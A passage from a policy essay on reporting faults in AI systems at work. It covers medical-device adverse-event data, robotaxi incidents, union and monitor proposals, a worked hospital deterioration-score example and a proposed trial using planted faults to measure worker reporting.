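These figures understate what workers contribute, because a nurse may tell the hospital, which tells the manufacturer, which files the report. The public data cannot show how often this happens. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices and found that 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. None recorded where the event took place.

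Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. They also argue that the reporting form suits hardware better than AI. Its categories are malfunction, injury and death, and none of them fits well when a model slowly becomes less accurate or errs more often for one group of patients.

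Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. In the BMJ study, nearly 30% were late or lacked the dates needed to tell. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) adds that 9.1% took more than 180 days to arrive and that a few manufacturers sent most of the late ones. If a developer updates its software every month, a report that takes six months describes a version that hospitals replaced months ago.

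Hospitals can raise the low number of reports. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* describes a hospital that recorded five device reports in 2010 and 30 in 2012, after it set up an electronic system and began passing confirmed events to a national database. The increase probably reflects more complete reporting rather than more dangerous devices.

### Vehicles, workplace inspectors and incident databases

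In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order would not have captured most of the incidents San Francisco's firefighters recorded, such as a robotaxi parking on a fire hose, because they were not crashes. Anyone can send NHTSA a safety complaint, but the form is better suited to a driver reporting faulty brakes than to a fire crew reporting 55 similar incidents.

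Workplace inspectorates take complaints directly from workers and can enter the site, so they are the most accessible route for a picker worried about a robot. But their powers are mostly over the employer. Safety+Health's *House subcommittee hearing explores AI and worker safety* reports that, at the February 2026 hearing, former OSHA head Doug Parker described an Ohio manufacturing worker whom a robot crushed against a wall because nobody had reprogrammed it after maintenance. OSHA can make such an employer change its procedures, but it has much less power to make the manufacturer redesign a robot that is easy to leave in a dangerous state.

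The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers every kind of AI. But it relies heavily on news stories and has no power to make anyone act, so a worker who wants a fault fixed would do better to start elsewhere. The database is more useful to researchers, and to developers who want to learn how systems like theirs have failed.

### Proposals for a larger worker role

The Center for Labor and a Just Economy has one of the most developed plans for connecting workplaces to regulators. Workers, unionised or not, would elect an "AI impact monitor" wherever an employer uses AI to monitor staff, collect private information about them or make decisions such as dismissals. The monitor could be a colleague or an outsider with technical knowledge, and would be paid for time spent training, a cost employers could recover through a tax credit. Monitors would record complaints and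 how employers resolved them, and regularly send anonymised totals to regulators, who would publish them and use them to plan inspections. Monitors would also enforce the minimum standards set by the Center's proposed sector commissions.

The main argument for this plan is that it would reach the many American workers who have no union. It is weak at detecting faults because totals leave out the useful details. A regulator who learns that 14 nurses complained about an alert would not know that all 14 cases involved dialysis patients. The plan also mainly covers software that manages workers, so it would need to be extended to tools that endanger patients or customers.

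Unions elsewhere have concentrated on the period before a system goes into use. Since 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation has called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft bill in 2024 that would make employers assess the risks of high-risk AI, consult workers about it and keep a register of such systems. A register would also help with fault reports by showing which workplaces to warn.

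In the United States, Sara Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America, argued for unions as the reporting channel. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, given to a House subcommittee in 2026, she said that a steward can raise an unexpected problem with a new AI system the same day, while the National Labor Relations Board had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases. A steward's speed helps within one company, but it doesn't alert other companies to the problem.

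Workers and safety staff usually lack the skills to test an AI system, so other proposals rely more on developers and employers. The NIOSH commentary suggests that developers and safety practitioners evaluate systems together, and discusses independent audits and certification. Such checks could find a two-point difference in error rates that no worker would notice. Industry witnesses at the February hearing stressed human oversight. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) recommends an oversight committee within the organisation and suggests reviewing ordinary safety-incident reports for signs that AI contributed. Most employers could start that review immediately and at little cost.

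Employers also have reasons to keep reports in-house at first. They hold the system's records, they can protect patients' privacy, and they can discard obvious mistakes before a regulator has to read them. But an audit before launch can't find a fault introduced by a later update, and an internal committee can't see faults at other companies. A regulator would want both approaches because they catch different faults.

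### One fault, from the ward to the regulator

Suppose 60 hospitals use software that scores how likely each patient is to deteriorate. Staff check low-scoring patients every eight hours and the others every hour. A faulty update makes the software treat pending blood tests as normal results. At 2 a.m. a nurse sees a grey, sweating patient with a very low score and no test results back yet.

The nurse presses a button beside the score and writes two sentences. The software attaches its version number and the data it used. Together they preserve details that neither could supply alone. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* observes that automatic logs may contain little about the clinical setting in which an error occurred. The nurse's name goes to a safety officer outside the ward's management. Reporting takes a minute or two of the nurse's time, and making it this easy leads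 to more false alarms.

The safety officer has four hours to rerun the score with the pending test marked as missing and then look at other patients who are waiting for results. This deadline stops managers from leaving the report unanswered, as they could with Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt. It also requires someone to be on call at night. If a hospital group received 200 such reports a year and each took three hours to check, that would be 600 hours of work a year.

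Whether to halt the system in the meantime depends on the chance that the fault is real and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Halting is worthwhile when

chance of a fault × harm from leaving it running > harm from halting.

If switching off the score for everyone would do a fifth as much harm as a real fault, the threshold is 20%. In the earlier illustrative figures, one report raised the chance of a hazard to 16% and two independent reports raised it to 39%, so the hospital would halt the system after the second report but not the first. A narrower measure has a lower threshold. If the hospital only returns patients with pending tests to hourly checks, and this does a twentieth as much harm as the fault, the threshold is 5% and one report is enough.

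The hospital therefore starts hourly checks for those patients as soon as the nurse reports, and ends them if the officer finds nothing wrong. The checks guard against harm during the investigation, but they add work to a night shift, sometimes for no reason, and other patients may wait longer.

Here the officer reproduces the fault before dawn. The hospital has 24 hours to send the developer the version number and an example with the patient's identity removed, and the developer then has two more days to warn every customer using that version. Without that warning, 59 hospitals would keep checking some very ill patients only every eight hours. The developer has to pay for the investigation, and it will have alarmed its customers needlessly if the hospital is wrong. It may also fear lawsuits, which is a reason to set the deadline by law rather than rely on goodwill.

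The hospital sends the same notice to the regulator, even though nobody has been hurt. The regulator searches for the product and version and finds two vague reports from other hospitals, each about a score that seemed "oddly low" for reasons the staff had not worked out. This step guards against a developer that tells each customer it is the only one with a problem, but it needs better databases than regulators have now. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that most device databases do not tag products as AI, that their search tools are limited, and that the same product may have different names in different countries. A common form and a permanent identifier for each version would solve much of this, but maintaining them would cost regulators and developers money every year.

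The nurse gets an acknowledgement by the end of the shift and, within two weeks, an explanation of what the officer found, what the hospital changed and whether the developer has fixed the software. If no answer comes, the nurse can send the original report directly to the regulator. Replying to the nurse probably takes fewer resources than any other step, and it guards against the nurse deciding that the next report is not worth writing.

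### Small workplaces and contractors

A care home with 20 staff is unlikely to have a safety officer on call. It also has too few people to notice many faults, so several homes would need to pool their reports. They could share an elected monitor and a safety officer. Sweden has long had regional safety representatives, appointed by unions, who visit small workplaces. The main difficulty is paying for these shared roles, since a small employer gains little from a report that mostly helps its competitors. A levy on developers for each customer could fund them, though developers would presumably pass it on in their prices.

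In a workplace with no union, an elected monitor can work only as long as the employer tolerates it, so being able to report directly to the regulator matters more. Direct reporting also matters more for contractors such as couriers, whom an app can punish by offering them fewer jobs. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy would extend its proposed protections to contractors who employ nobody and have invested in little more than their own car or tools. Regulators could also require platforms to keep records of how they allocated jobs before and after a complaint.

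### Confidentiality and mixed motives

Employers worry that reports will expose patients' data or commercial secrets, and workers worry about being identified. The FDA addresses both concerns by keeping two versions of each report. According to its *MDR Data Files* page, it removes trade secrets and the identities of the person and facility from the published one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether three reports came from three hospitals or one, which greatly affects the reports' value as evidence. Regulators could solve most of this problem by giving each facility a random code, although a hospital with an unusual patient might still be recognisable.

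A harder problem is that workers' interest in safety can conflict with their interest in keeping their jobs. Staff have a reason to look for faults in a system they expect to replace them, and to overlook faults in one that spares them tedious work. If a union delayed a good risk score to protect jobs, patients could die. An employer could also dismiss a sound warning as an attempt to protect jobs.

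Judging reports by whether someone can reproduce the fault, as the safety officer did, helps because the result doesn't depend on the nurse's motives. Separate guarantees about jobs, like Kaiser's, would help too. But some disputes will involve both jobs and safety. If an employer cuts staff because an AI system works well, and the remaining staff can no longer check its output, the job losses are also a safety issue.

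### When few workers are left near the process

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little supervision, weaken the case for relying on the person beside the machine. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with agents and five supervisors. If each supervisor has the same chance of noticing and reporting a fault as in the earlier model, the chance that anyone reports it falls from 70% to 3%. The supervisors may also see only a summary written by another AI system.

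The insurer could replace some of the lost observation by having supervisors check a random sample of claims. If a fault affects 2% of claims and a supervisor who reads the original file recognises it half the time, a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of revealing it. At 15 minutes per claim, the checks would take 50 hours. The supervisors would need access to the files, time set aside for the checks and enough practice to remember how to assess a claim.

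People outside a company still see the results of its AI agents' work. A doctor's receptionist may notice that one insurer has begun rejecting the same treatment every time, and claimants notice when their own claims fail. Reporting systems for agents should therefore accept reports from outsiders, like the San Francisco firefighters who reported on Cruise and Waymo. Members of the public have less information than employees and no employer paying for their time, so their reports will be harder to check.

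### A feasible trial

Nobody has tested a complete design like this, but a hospital group or warehouse company could do so in 15 months. It might use 24 sites over five quarters. No site would have the new powers in the first quarter. In each later quarter, six more sites, chosen at random, would receive the whole package of reporting, deadlines, halts and answers. All the sites would have it by the end, which should make the trial easier for unions to accept. The random order would allow a fair comparison, much as in Boudreau's experiment with safety committees.

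Researchers could plant harmless faults and measure what share of them workers report, because nobody knows how many real faults there are to find. Airport security services already test their staff by inserting images of imaginary weapons into X-ray screens. A hospital could add a fictional patient to a ward's list with a score that contradicts the patient's record. A warehouse could send a picker to a shelf that does not exist. Staff would know in advance that there would be tests, but not when. Researchers would remove each fault after a day and should never change a real patient's score.

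Planting four faults per site each quarter would give 480 in all, half of them at sites that already had the new powers. If workers normally reported 30% of faults and the powers raised this to 50%, about 93 faults in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. A cautious researcher might double that figure, because people at the same site tend to behave alike. Having 240 in each half would still leave some margin for changes over time, such as staff getting better at spotting tests.

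The trial should measure four things:

- Faults found. Researchers would count planted faults separately from real ones, which an independent panel would confirm.
- Time to correction. The clock would start when the fault appeared, and faults that nobody corrected would stay in the figures.
- False alarms. The panel would count reports with no fault behind them, and the hours that staff spent on checks and unnecessary halts.
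- Retaliation. Researchers would compare the shifts, discipline and departures of workers who reported with those of similar colleagues, and run confidential surveys.

Retaliation would be the hardest to measure because it is often subtle and may come months later. Researchers should follow workers for at least a year after the trial, and even then 24 sites might be too few to detect a small increase in retaliation.

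Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Some should be faults that individual workers are expected to miss, such as a small difference in scores between two groups of fictional patients. A second set of sites could spend the same money on technical audits instead. If the audits found the faults that workers were expected to miss, and the workers found the contradictory scores, an employer would know roughly how to divide its budget between audits and worker reporting.
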